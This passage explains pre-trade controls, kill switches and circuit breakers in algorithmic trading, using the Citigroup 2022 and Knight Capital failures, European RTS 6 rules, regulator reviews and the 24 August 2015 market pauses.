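At 08:56, a window appeared listing 711 warnings, only the first 18 of them visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which the trader couldn't override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader overrode them all at once without reading the whole list. The warning about the total value of the basket was at the bottom, and because of the missing data it didn't give a figure. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final window that showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion.

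Automatic controls stopped most of the basket before or during trading:

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected some orders | 7 | $7 billion |
| Other controls suspended orders during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| The rest could still trade until the trader canceled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

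Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in total. The execution algorithm also limited the damage, because it was spreading the sale over the whole day.

The most important missing control was a hard block on the total value of a basket, which would have stopped the entire order. Citigroup's New York desk had had one in place since 2013. Another control, which suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage, was too loose. Staff had raised the threshold from 5 to 15 per cent at the start of the COVID pandemic, and nobody had reviewed it in the two years since. The control suspended only eight of the orders.

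The people who should have noticed the mistake also missed it. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk at 08:48. That gave the covering desk eight minutes to settle in, about half the minimum that Bainbridge mentions for plant operators. Then, within six seconds, 284 alerts about very large orders appeared in its monitoring system.

The covering desk didn't escalate them. As prices fell, its staff answered clients' questions, called other trading desks and searched the news for a cause. They didn't at first suspect one of Citigroup's own orders. A separate team was responsible for spotting disorderly markets, but its system had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team e-mailed the covering desk at 09:31, heard nothing and followed up four hours later.

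The trader had found the mistake long before then, more or less by chance. At 09:07, the trader opened a risk screen to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. The screen should have shown a position of plus $1.075 billion, but it showed minus $800 million, and the figure was changing rapidly. After several attempts, the trader canceled the order at 09:10:30, almost 14 minutes after the selling began and more than three minutes after seeing that something was wrong.

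A single number revealed the problem after hundreds of alerts had failed to, because the trader knew what the number should be. Bainbridge had suggested that displays show target values for this reason, though she warned that operators won't watch even these if failures are very rare.

Within five minutes of the start of the selling, an index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4 per cent below its previous close. Other firms' programs may have added to the fall by reacting to Citigroup's orders. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30 per cent discount for settling.

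Citigroup had an earlier, smaller monitoring failure in May 2018. A client was moving a holding from another bank, so a desk had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the same time. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. The staff who handled rejections resubmitted part of the buy order but didn't see the rejected sell order until the closing auction was over. Citigroup bought 2 million shares with no price limit and no matching sale, and lost $2.7 million.

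The monitoring system had neither linked the two orders nor ranked alerts by importance, so staff dealt with them in sequence. By 2022, according to the PRA, the system showed that the 284 alerts came from one desk and one trader, but this did not prompt the covering desk to act.

### How trading firms try to prevent accidents

Knight and Citigroup are known for their failures, so their cases give a one-sided picture of how firms supervise trading. *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) draws on 189 interviews at 141 institutions between 2017 and 2020, mostly at firms that specialise in algorithmic trading. It uses two theories of accidents to interpret the findings.

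Charles Perrow's normal accident theory holds that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems with complex interactions and tight coupling. Complex interactions are sequences of events that nobody planned or can immediately understand. Tight coupling means that one part's output is another part's input, with little slack between them, so people have little time to intervene. A runaway interaction between trading bots has both features. Perrow also argued that safety devices can increase the danger by adding complexity or making people overconfident.

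Research on high-reliability organisations gives more reason for optimism. These organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, run dangerous operations with few accidents. Their staff look for small failures and report them before they grow. They are wary of simple explanations, and in an emergency they defer to whoever has the most expertise, regardless of rank. But Min and Borch point out that most of these organisations are public bodies with little competition. A trading firm that stops whenever something looks odd may lose business to one that doesn't.

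The researchers focused most on Tyler Capital, a London firm with about 50 staff whose trading programs use machine learning. In February 2017, a ship dragging its anchor cut both transatlantic cables that the firm used to monitor its programs. The programs ran on a server next to the exchange's computers in Illinois, so they kept trading, but staff could no longer watch them closely.

Staff learned of the loss from an automatic alert, and the head of trading took charge under the firm's prepared procedure. He tried the exchange's monitoring tool, judged it too slow to be reliable, and used the kill switch. The firm stopped its programs because it could no longer supervise them properly, even though they appeared to be working.

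Still, it took almost 30 minutes to use the kill switch. Min and Borch expect that most firms would react much faster to a critical failure, but note that Knight's collapse took only 45 minutes. The procedure specified who would decide, but several people had to assess the problem before he decided.

Firms can also harm the market when many of them pause trading as a precaution at the same time, as their systems did during the Flash Crash of 2010. Late data caused some of those pauses. The New York Stock Exchange's public data on some stocks arrived more than 20 seconds late on average, while its faster private feeds were only slightly delayed. Many firms stop trading if the two differ. The official investigators didn't consider these data-related pauses a dominant cause of the crash, but later researchers cited by Min and Borch gave them a larger role.

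### Who may stop trading, and what a mistake costs them

At Knight, senior staff could see the positions and technicians could change the code, but neither group had a procedure for deciding when to disconnect. Tyler Capital avoided this problem by putting one person in charge.

Baxter and Cartlidge think the authority to stop should depend on what is being stopped. A firm could let software shut down a single faulty system, but closing an exchange or a whole market should require some coordination between traders, exchanges and regulators. They also see a conflict of interest in having traders watch over a market, because traders can profit from anything odd they see in it, whereas air traffic controllers are independent of the airlines.

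Stopping a program that was working properly can be expensive. If it was halfway through a hedge, the firm keeps the risk it was trying to shed. With $1 billion of unhedged shares, a 1 per cent fall in prices costs the firm $10 million. A market maker also loses the income from quoting, though it may not break any obligation by stopping. According to Min and Borch, the London Stock Exchange required its derivatives market makers to be present for only half of a normal trading day.

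A supervisor must weigh this cost against the risk of waiting. Let C be the cost of a needless stop, L the loss that a stop would avoid if the fault is real, and p the probability that it is real. Stopping makes sense if pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which means that p must be greater than

C / (C + L)

Suppose a needless stop costs the firm $100,000, while waiting another minute during a real fault costs $10 million, as it did on average at Knight. The supervisor should then stop the program once the probability of a real fault reaches about 1 per cent. At that threshold, 99 out of 100 stops would be needless.

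The supervisor may weigh a needless stop against a late one very differently from the firm, because everyone can see who pressed the button, while several people usually share the blame for stopping late. Suppose the supervisor expects a needless stop to be one-fifth as bad for their career as a late one. The same formula then gives a threshold of 1/6, or about 17 per cent, so the supervisor will wait for much stronger evidence than the firm should want.

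These figures are invented, but the problem is general. When delay is much more expensive than a needless stop, supervisors will stop too late if their firm punishes needless stops. A no-blame rule could help by protecting any stop that was reasonable given what the supervisor knew at the time. It would help little if it protected only the stops that turned out to be right, because most good decisions to stop would still be punishable. The rule would also need limits, since stopping too readily can drain liquidity, as it did in 2010.

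### Drills, procedures and the evidence for them

Bainbridge thought the right response to a failure depends on its speed. If a shutdown is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. If a failure takes only seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the system. For somewhat slower failures, operators can gain time with a response they have practised until it is automatic. Disconnecting a faulty program before trying to understand it could be such a response, if staff have practised it often enough to do it under pressure.

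Simulated practice cannot cover faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching operators general strategies for solving problems. She added that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get so little experience of failure.

Training also has to keep up with the technology. Airline pilots must train regularly, but Baxter and Cartlidge report that pilots' manual skills, such as recovering from a stall, were still eroding as pilots relied more on automation. Skill loss is probably harder to avoid in trading, where firms typically introduce new algorithms every few weeks.

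In 2018, Tyler Capital ran an unusually demanding disaster simulation with help from an American law firm. In the scenario, Tyler Capital's trading strategies interacted badly, built up large positions and set off a market panic while its usual monitoring was broken. The lawyers then questioned Tyler Capital as regulators would. Staff had to relax some of the company's controls to make the scenario possible.

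The lawyers concluded that the firm's protections were extremely strong, and Tyler Capital tightened some of its monitoring procedures as a result. The exercise did test the protections, but the firm was paying the people who assessed it. Min and Borch also don't report how quickly staff reacted, so the exercise can't show whether drills lead to faster stops.

A drill can cause an incident. In October 2011, Knight ran a weekend disaster recovery test with artificial data. On Monday morning, one of its desks was still using that data to produce quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight made changes to prevent that mistake from recurring, but didn't consider more broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Baxter and Cartlidge recommend copying aviation's independent accident investigations. Such an investigation might have led Knight to consider its other systems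 before August 2012.

Following written procedures can also make a bad situation worse. Baxter and Cartlidge give the example of a checklist used before the crash of Swissair Flight 111. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, call a solution an "irony" if it increases the problem it is supposed to reduce. They apply the idea to training, procedures, design and automation, the main tools of human factors engineering. Citigroup's list of 711 warnings is an example from design, because it was so long that the trader could easily click past it.

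Little of this advice has been tested directly. Baxter and Cartlidge drew their lessons from similarities between flying and trading, and presented them as a starting point. Min and Borch studied one unusually careful firm in depth, but did not measure whether firms with preset authority or a no-blame culture have fewer accidents. The SEC thought a simple double-check of the new code could have prevented Knight's losses. This is very plausible, but the SEC made that judgement after the event.

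Citigroup's mistake tested two kinds of control, though only once. The trader overrode all the soft blocks, but the hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket. Within two weeks, Citigroup introduced a hard block for any basket worth over $4 billion. This would have stopped the $444 billion basket, but the sales that coincided with a 4 per cent fall in European shares came to only $1.4 billion, which is below that limit.

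## Kill switches: stopping one firm's programs

If a harmful order gets past a firm's pre-trade controls, staff can use a kill switch to stop the program that sent it. The switch cancels the firm's open orders and blocks new ones, but it can't undo completed trades. The firm keeps whatever position it held when the switch took effect and has no program to manage it.

### What happens when someone uses the switch

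A well-designed kill switch blocks new orders before it cancels the ones already waiting at each exchange. A market maker's program normally replaces its quotes when they disappear, so if the switch canceled the old orders first, the program could put new ones in the book within microseconds.

A cancellation takes time to reach the exchange, and if the order trades before then, the trade stands. Staff know the firm's real position only when the exchange has confirmed what happened to each order.

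The program may also keep running while blocked, calculating orders that it can't send. If it stores them, lifting the block could release a burst of orders at outdated prices. Staff need to clear these orders before they lift the block.

The legal definition of a kill switch in Europe is narrower than the usual one. The European Commission's regulation on algorithmic trading firms, known as RTS 6, defines "kill functionality" as the ability to immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders. Shutting down the program that sent them is a separate duty. A firm that only cancels orders may have to do so again a moment later, because the program may still be sending new ones.

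### A market maker with half a hedge

Suppose a market maker's program offers to buy shares in a stock index fund at 99.99 and sell them at 100.01. The firm doesn't want to bet on the index, so whenever the program buys fund shares, it sells index futures of the same value as a hedge.

An investor sells the program 50,000 fund shares for about $5 million. The program responds with an order to sell 20 futures worth $250,000 each. After eight have traded, a risk manager, alarmed by an unusual number of messages, uses the firm's kill switch.

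| Trade or order | Status before the switch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase of 50,000 fund shares | Complete | The firm still owns $5 million of shares |
| Sale of 8 futures | Complete | The firm is still hedged for $2 million |
| Sale of 12 more futures | Waiting | The switch cancels the order |
| Quotes for the fund | Waiting | The switch cancels them |

The firm now has $3 million of unhedged shares. If the index falls by 1 per cent, it loses $50,000 on the shares and gains $20,000 on the futures, a net loss of $30,000. It had expected to earn about one cent a share, or $500, from the whole trade. A fall of about 0.017 per cent would erase that profit.

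Staff could sell the other 12 futures by hand, but if two of those futures had already sold before the cancellation arrived, the firm would sell two too many. Staff could instead sell 30,000 of the fund shares. Either sale would add to the pressure on a falling market. Waiting would avoid that but leave the firm with an unintended bet on the index.

RTS 6 requires firms' business continuity plans to include other ways to manage outstanding orders and positions after a shutdown, as well as a policy on when to use the kill function.

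### Switches at five levels

The firm in the example stopped all its programs, but it could have stopped only the one quoting the fund. Its broker or one of the exchanges could also have intervened.

| Level | What the switch stops | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Program | One program, perhaps in one stock | Other programs may have the same fault |
| Desk | All of a desk's programs | It may interrupt hedges for other desks |
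| Firm | All the firm's orders on every exchange | It leaves all the firm's positions without a program to manage them |
| Broker | Everything a client sends through that broker | The client may still trade through another broker |
| Exchange | All the firm's orders on that exchange | The firm may still trade elsewhere |

A narrow switch does less damage if staff know which program is at fault, but a wider one is safer if they don't. Staff can choose between them only if they can trace each order, so RTS 6 requires firms to be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for it.

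A broker that gives clients direct access to an exchange must be able to stop their orders and suspend their access. It must also check those orders with its own controls, separate from the client's, and only the broker may set the limits. Exchanges must have a kill function too, according to Trust Street's *Surveilling for disorderly trading* (2018), a blog summary of the European rules for trading venues.

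Exchange and broker switches are useful when a firm can't stop its own programs, but they can also stop only one side of a hedge. If the futures exchange in the example had suspended the market maker, the program might have kept buying fund shares on the stock exchange without being able to hedge them. Someone at the firm would have had to stop those purchases quickly.

After Knight Capital's failure, the Chicago Fed researchers listed four controls that might have contained the loss. One was a kill switch that could stop trading at one or more levels. The other three were limits on the number of orders a firm can send in a given period, the position it can build up during a day and the money it can lose. The researchers also recommended that each company involved in a trade have a risk manager who can respond quickly when exposures exceed the limits.

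### Why the switch should be independent

A kill switch built into a trading program can fail along with the program. If the program is stuck sending orders, it may never process the command to stop. An independent switch has to sit between the program and the exchange, where it can block orders whatever the program is doing.

A kill switch needs its own way to send cancellations. RTS 6 requires firms to limit the number of messages they send to an exchange, and the limit covers cancellations as well as new orders. If a firm has 50,000 open orders and a limit of 1,000 messages a second, a kill switch that cancels them one at a time under that limit needs at least 50 seconds, and longer if the faulty program is using part of the allowance. A single command telling the exchange to cancel everything would avoid this delay.

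A firm may also depend on another company's software, and having to contact the supplier would delay a shutdown. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the European Union's securities regulator, recommends that firms be able to suspend an outsourced algorithm without the supplier's consent or help.

The people watching a program should be independent as well. RTS 6 requires both the trader in charge and a separate risk control function to monitor the program in real time. ESMA doesn't consider the head of a trading desk independent of the desk's traders. It also rules out the IT department, because IT staff lack the powers and procedures to challenge a trader.

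Even an independent kill switch could miss some of the orders it is supposed to cancel if it hasn't been updated for new exchanges or order types. ESMA says firms should consider retesting their systems after certain changes, including changes to a kill switch's logic.

### Automatic or human triggers

The main argument for an automatic trigger is speed. Dave Lauer, a former high-frequency trader at Citadel, began campaigning for automatic detection of trading faults around the time he took part in an SEC discussion of the Knight failure. In WatersTechnology's *Should Kill Switches be Fully Automated?*, he argues that people can't monitor such complex systems and that computers should do it instead.

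Knight's router made roughly 19,000 trades per customer order, so its fault was well suited to an automatic trigger. ESMA now expects firms to compare the running total of the small orders an algorithm sends with the size of the original order, partly to catch loops. If Knight had run this check outside the router, it could probably have stopped the fault within seconds, without anyone having to understand the cause.

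Other faults are harder to tell apart from bad luck. Suppose a program's profit or loss each minute has a standard deviation of $10,000, and a kill switch stops the program whenever it loses more than $40,000 in a minute. If the results follow a bell curve centred on zero, a healthy program will cross this limit about three times in a year of 252 trading days. A firm with 50 such programs would have about 156 false stops a year. If each stop costs $5,000 in lost income and unfinished hedges, the annual total is about $780,000.

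Raising the limit to $50,000 would reduce the false stops to about 1.4 a year, at a cost of roughly $7,000. The higher limit would hardly delay the response to a runaway interaction. If the loss per minute doubles every minute, it takes about 19 seconds to grow from $40,000 to $50,000. If it doubles every 0.3 seconds, the delay is a tenth of a second.

But a fault that steadily loses $45,000 a minute would now never trigger the switch. It would lose $2.7 million in an hour, so the firm would need another limit on the total loss, or a person who notices that the losses aren't stopping. Actual trading also produces far more extreme minutes than a bell curve predicts. These tend to cluster in turbulent markets, so many of the false stops would happen on the same few days.

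A supervisor may know things that the trigger doesn't measure, such as that a loss on one screen matches a gain at another desk, or that a central bank has just made an announcement. This knowledge can prevent a false stop, but only if the supervisor has time to use it.

Under RTS 6, a program that repeats a strategy too often is stopped automatically, and a person must approve the restart. The firm doesn't have to wait for a person while losses may be growing, but someone has to look at the program before it can do more damage. The person may still restart it too early, especially if every minute out of the market costs money.

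This is a sensible default for other faults that are easy to recognize, such as trading more shares than the customer ordered. For ambiguous losses, the firm could set a lower limit that alerts a supervisor and a higher one that stops the program. The supervisor would then have time to investigate, and the program would still stop at the higher limit if the supervisor didn't respond.

### When many firms stop at once

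A kill switch can protect one firm and still make a runaway interaction worse, as firms' automatic pauses probably did during the Flash Crash of 2010. This could happen more often if kill switches become more common and more sensitive.

The simple model of loop gain shows when this is a danger. Suppose a firm's programs do a share *a* of all the selling in response to a price fall, and provide a share *b* of the buy orders that absorb it. If the firm stops, the selling shrinks to (1 − *a*) of its previous amount. The remaining orders in the book are (1 − *b*) of what they were, so each sale moves the price further. The new gain is

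g × (1 − a) / (1 − b)

The gain falls if *a* is greater than *b*, and rises if *b* is greater than *a*. For a market with a gain of 1.2, three different firms would have these effects:

| Firm's share of the selling | Firm's share of the buy orders | Gain after it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 1.01 |
| 10% | 10% | 1.20 |
| 5% | 20% | 1.43 |

Stopping the first firm almost ends the runaway interaction, while stopping the third makes it grow faster. But a firm generally knows only its own sales and orders, not its share of the market's reactions, so it may not know which of the three it resembles.

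One proposed solution is graduated limits instead of a complete stop. Suppose ten market makers provide equal shares of the buy orders in a market with a gain of 0.8, and none of them adds to the selling. If three withdraw, the gain rises to about 1.14, enough to start a runaway interaction. If those three halve the size of their quotes instead, the gain rises only to about 0.94.

But if all ten halve their quotes, the gain rises to 1.6, which is worse than if three had left altogether. A gentler response helps only if it doesn't make many more firms respond. Firms could reduce this risk by setting different limits, so that they don't all cut their quotes at the same price.

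ESMA's briefing describes several ways a firm can respond to real-time alerts. The firm can stop an algorithm in one financial instrument, in one market or for one client, or stop it entirely. It can also cancel orders, withdraw from the market or use the kill function. ESMA expects the response to be proportionate to the possible disruption, but doesn't explain how a firm should estimate the number of other firms about to withdraw.

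Another proposal is to block only orders that would add to a firm's risk. The market maker with a partial hedge could then finish selling its futures, but only if the switch assessed the fund shares and futures together. A switch that assessed only the futures would block the hedge because the sales would increase the futures position from 8 contracts to 20. The firm also needs accurate data on its positions, which Knight's overloaded risk screen couldn't provide.

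Even with accurate positions, this rule would not necessarily calm the market. An investor who sells because of a stop-loss or a margin call is reducing risk, as is a market maker that sells what it has just bought, and such sales can drive a runaway interaction. A rule that allows these sales but blocks new purchases could leave many sellers and very few buyers.

The danger of many firms withdrawing at once depends heavily on what triggers their kill switches. Faulty software can make one firm trade more shares than its customers ordered, but this is unlikely to happen at many firms at the same moment. A sharp price fall or a jump in volatility affects every firm at once. Firms can therefore set sensitive automatic stops for their own malfunctions, but should be more cautious about withdrawing completely in response to market moves. They should still stop a program that is clearly broken,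 since its orders may do harm rather than provide dependable liquidity.

### The legal duties

RTS 6 turns many of these choices into legal duties for firms that trade by algorithm in the European Union:

| Article | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| 2 | Give compliance staff direct access to the kill function, or constant contact with someone who has it |
| 3 | Employ enough staff with the right skills, and give risk and compliance staff the authority to challenge traders |
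| 12 | Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately, at any or all trading venues |
| 14 | Be able to shut down a program without creating disorderly trading, and test the arrangements every year |
| 16 | Monitor algorithmic trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of the relevant event |
| 17 | Monitor its market and credit risk continuously and act when a post-trade control is triggered |

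The five-second limit applies only to the alert. Staff must then respond "in a timely manner", and the firm must have a process for taking remedial action "as soon as possible", including an orderly withdrawal from the market where necessary. According to the regulation's introduction, the speed of this response should reflect a reasonable level of efficiency and expense. The kill function must work immediately, but no article sets a deadline for deciding to use it.

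The duty to withdraw in an orderly way partly addresses the objection about liquidity. A firm must consider the effects of its own shutdown in advance, but it can't know what the market will be like if its competitors leave too. RTS 6 also requires firms to test the channels exchanges use to reach their monitoring staff, so an exchange could call several firms during an emergency if there is time.

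Having a trader authorise every order may prevent some mistakes, but a firm still needs a kill function and real-time monitoring if a computer determines the price, size or timing of those orders. According to ESMA, this is still algorithmic trading.

Britain kept RTS 6, a European Commission regulation, after leaving the European Union. In the FCA handbook's version, the article on annual self-assessments changed in October 2025, while the articles on the kill function and real-time monitoring still date from January 2021. In its *Wholesale Markets Regulatory Priorities* (2026), the FCA tells firms to make sure their trading controls are robust and says it will keep monitoring how they use algorithms.

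American rules focus more on brokers and exchanges. The SEC's market access rule took effect in July 2011. According to the Chicago Fed researchers, it requires brokers to maintain controls and supervisory procedures "reasonably designed" to limit the financial exposure from customers with direct market access. A trading firm's orders must therefore pass its broker's checks, even if the firm has checks of its own.

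The CFTC strengthened its risk management rules for futures brokers in 2012. Its Electronic Trading Risk Principles, adopted in 2020, require exchanges to have rules for preventing, detecting and mitigating disruptions from electronic trading, to apply their own pre-trade controls to all electronic orders, and to notify the CFTC promptly of significant disruptions. These American rules are less prescriptive than RTS 6, which specifically requires each trading firm to have a kill function.

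### What the inspections found

Two recent reviews looked at how firms follow the European and British rules. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten principal trading firms of various sizes. FCA staff began with each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents, then asked for more data and held meetings about specific areas.

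All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls, and most had improved their self-assessments since a similar review in 2018. The firms introduced new algorithms cautiously, with small trial trades that staff watched closely. But some firms' simulations were unsophisticated or didn't cover a wide range of market conditions.

The findings about people were more mixed. Compliance staff at some firms could challenge an algorithm's developers in detail, while others knew too little about the technology to do so effectively. Some firms kept lists of algorithms that didn't name the people approved to operate them, and some firms hadn't clearly defined who was responsible for pre-trade and post-trade controls. In an emergency, staff at these firms could lose time finding out whom to call.

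At some firms, a few people had to handle a large number of alerts about possible market abuse. A firm can therefore meet a requirement to generate alerts without having enough staff to handle them comfortably. The same firms wouldn't necessarily be slow to use a kill switch, because these alerts are usually meant for later investigation rather than an immediate stop.

The FCA asked two of the firms for attestations (formal confirmations) that they were making the required progress, according to its 2025 reply to a freedom of information request, *Information on algorithmic trading controls*. As of September 2025, the FCA had requested no further data since completing the review.

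Ten firms are also a small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random and all ten had adequate controls, up to about 26 per cent of such firms could still have inadequate ones, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

ESMA and national regulators inspected pre-trade controls more broadly in 2024 to follow up on the 2022 Nordic flash crash, which a mistaken Citigroup order had set off. ESMA announced the results on 2 July 2025, as Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reported, and published a more detailed briefing on 26 February 2026. Most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading and risk management, but their practices varied widely and weren't always robust.

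ESMA recommends that a soft block require active input, such as re-entering the order's details, and that repeated warnings alert the monitoring staff. Both measures would address weaknesses seen at Citigroup. A trader who had to retype the size of the $444 billion basket might have noticed the mistake. ESMA also wants firms to prevent traders from getting around a hard block by splitting the order.

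The briefing is not binding, so these recommendations show what ESMA wants firms to do rather than what they already do. ESMA also expects firms to keep statistics on their pre-trade controls, including at least how often each one is triggered. These statistics could help firms find controls that raise too many false alarms or never seem to be triggered.

Neither review reports how quickly staff noticed an alert, decided to act or stopped a program. The FCA doesn't mention any tests of kill switches, and ESMA gives no figures for how often firms used them, how many of those stops were unnecessary or what happened to the positions left open. The reviews are reasonable evidence that most firms have controls and people assigned to monitor them, but almost no evidence about whether those people can stop a runaway interaction in time.

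Regulators could get some of this evidence from unannounced drills. A firm could inject a simulated fault into a copy of its trading system and record when the alert appeared, when someone responded, when the block took effect and when the last cancellation was confirmed. The slowest responses would matter more than the average, because a firm that usually takes ten seconds can still lose a lot of money if it once takes ten minutes. Drills with several firms could also test whether one firm's shutdown causes others to shut down.

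## Pausing or slowing the whole market

A circuit breaker stops everyone on an exchange at once, unlike a kill switch, which stops one firm while its competitors keep trading. Market makers therefore don't have to guess whether the others are about to leave, and programs can't react to each other's trades on that exchange until it reopens.

### What a pause changes

During most pauses, the exchange accepts new orders and cancellations but executes no trades. Without trades, stop-loss orders are not triggered, and an algorithm that sells a fixed share of trading volume has no volume to follow.

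Stopping trades doesn't by itself lower the loop gain. In the earlier example, traders canceled a third of the buy orders in a futures market, which raised the gain from 0.8 to 1.2. If buyers put those orders back during the pause, the gain returns to 0.8 and the selling dies out. If nobody does, trading restarts with the gain still at 1.2 and prices keep falling.

Exchanges therefore usually reopen with an auction, which gives buyers a reason to come. Suppose sellers want to sell 900 shares at any price, and there are buy orders for 300 shares each at 99.90, 99.70 and 99.40. In normal trading, the price would fall through all three levels and could trigger stop-loss orders on the way. In an auction, all 900 shares trade at one price. The exchange first publishes the price the auction would currently produce, 99.40. An investor who thinks the shares are worth more can then offer to buy 600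 at 99.80, and all 900 sell at that price.

During a pause, people can check whether a price is real, look for a faulty order of their own, or call clients who might want to buy. But a pause also prevents anyone who needs to trade from doing so. On 17 March 2011, the yen rose by about 4 per cent in 25 minutes while some brokers' systems for small investors were shut for their daily break. According to BIS's *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017), a report by a committee of central banks, those investors could neither add money to their accounts nor close their positions before automatic stop-losses closed them.

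### Brakes from a few seconds to a whole day

CME designed its Stop Logic for stop-loss orders. In 2003, Farrell, Krause and Chadid applied for a patent, assigned to the exchange, on a system that checks the price at which a stop order would trade before the order can cause a spike. USLegal's *Stop Logic Functionality Law and Legal Definition* says that the exchange pauses matching for 5 to 20 seconds if the triggered orders would push the price past a preset value. This mechanism paused the E-mini for five seconds in 2010.

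A related CME mechanism responds to any very fast price move, whatever kind of order causes it. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes how it works:

1. The price of the main contract moves by more than a preset number of ticks (the smallest price steps) within a preset time.
2. The exchange's computer stops matching that contract. For futures on shares, metals, energy, Treasuries and currencies, it stops the whole group of related contracts. It also pauses the options on them.
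3. Traders can enter, change or cancel futures orders while the exchange publishes the price at which the market would reopen.
4. When the time is up, the computer checks whether that price falls within a new, wider range. If it does, the market reopens. If not, the pause continues for another interval, up to a maximum number of times.

The market can reopen without anyone's approval, although staff can intervene. If a single market order would trigger a pause, the computer cancels that order and keeps the market open.

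For slower moves, CME compares the price with its highest and lowest levels over the past hour. CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* gives the limit for cryptocurrency, energy and metal futures as 10 per cent. If a bitcoin future settled at $100,000 the day before and has traded as high as $104,000 in the past hour, a fall below $94,000 would stop trading for two minutes. In the last five minutes of the day, the pause lasts five seconds, according to CME Group.

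American exchanges jointly run a system of price bands for individual shares, called Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD). The bands lie a set percentage above and below the average price over the previous five minutes, according to the LULD Plan's website. For most of the day, they are set at 5 per cent for large companies and some exchange-traded funds, and 10 per cent for most other shares. Shares at $3 or less have wider bands, such as 20 per cent for those from $0.75 to $3, as MEMX's *Evolving Investor Protections for 24-Hour Trading* (2025) sets out.

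Nobody may trade a share outside its price bands. If the lowest sell offer falls to the lower band, buyers must take the offers at that price, or sellers must withdraw them, within 15 seconds. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading in it on all exchanges for at least five minutes, then reopens it with an auction.

In *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, Moise and Flaherty (2017) counted how often this happened over less than four months. Shares in the large-company group reached the 15-second stage on 28 per cent of days and had a pause on 18 per cent. Most of these episodes ended within the 15 seconds. After a pause, prices tended to return to the earlier bands, which suggests that many of the moves came from a temporary lack of orders. But prices might have returned without a pause, and the researchers found no reduction in canceled trades, which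 they used as a proxy for obviously mistaken ones. The plan's operators see no need to change the percentages, according to its *LULD 2025 Annual Report*.

Another American trading halt covers all shares at once. If the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, every exchange stops trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 per cent triggers a second 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. The first two thresholds don't apply after 3:25 p.m. CME stops trading in its share-index futures at the same levels, but reopens them after 10 minutes.

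European exchanges mostly use volatility auctions. If the next trade in a share would be too far from the last price, or from the price in the last auction, the exchange switches that share from normal trading to an auction. The auction typically lasts a few minutes and ends at a random moment, so nobody can wait until the last instant to change an order. If the price is still far from those reference prices, the exchange can extend the auction. European law requires exchanges to be able to halt or restrict trading after a sharp move, but each exchange sets its own thresholds, so a share can pause on one exchange and continue trading on another.

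| Brake | Trigger | Length | Who reopens the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| CME Velocity Logic | A preset move within a very short time | Seconds, with extensions | The exchange's computer |
| CME hourly limit | 10% for cryptocurrency, energy and metals; 3.5% for US share indices overnight | Two minutes | The exchange's computer |
| US single-share bands | 5% or 10% for most shares, if it lasts 15 seconds | At least five minutes | The listing exchange |
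| US market-wide thresholds | 7%, 13% or 20% in the S&P 500 | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day | Each listing exchange, for its own shares |
| European volatility auction | A range set by each exchange | Usually a few minutes | The exchange, sometimes with staff involved |

### 24 August 2015: more than a thousand pauses

American shares opened on Monday, 24 August 2015 after heavy selling in Asia. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that the E-mini had reached its limit of 5 per cent below Friday's close before the opening. CME paused trading in it from 9:25 to 9:30. Shares began trading at 9:30, and within five minutes SPY, the large fund that tracks the S&P 500, was down 7.8 per cent.

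The circuit breaker stops the whole market when the index falls 7 per cent. It followed this rule correctly, but the index showed a fall of only 5.2 per cent because many of its prices were out of date. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reprints the SEC staff's summary, explains that the index used prices only from the exchange that lists each share. The New York Stock Exchange opens its shares partly by hand, and by 9:35 it had opened just 38 per cent of its companies in the index. The index still counted the rest at Friday's closing prices. If half an index by value is down 8 per cent and the other half hasn't opened, the index shows a fall of 4 per cent.

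The single-share bands, however, set off 1,278 pauses. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Most of these products are exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares or bonds and trade like shares. On average, trading in each of the 327 products paused more than three times, for at least 16 minutes in total.

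Arbitrage normally keeps a fund's price close to the value of its basket, but it doesn't work well if many shares in the basket haven't opened or are paused. This probably contributed to the trouble but can't fully explain it. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC’s Aug. 24 Data Dump*, points out that a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 fell just as far below the value of its basket as a similar S&P 500 fund. The Nasdaq fund held no shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange, and Nasdaq's shares had all opened on time.

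In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy (2016) looked for what the paused funds had in common. The quarter of funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were 7 times more likely to pause than the quarter with the smallest. The same comparison gave a ratio of 5 for the loss of orders from the book and 21 for how closely a fund normally followed the S&P 500. Investors who wanted to get out of American shares quickly would have sold these funds. The study can't show whether trading programs were also reacting to each other.

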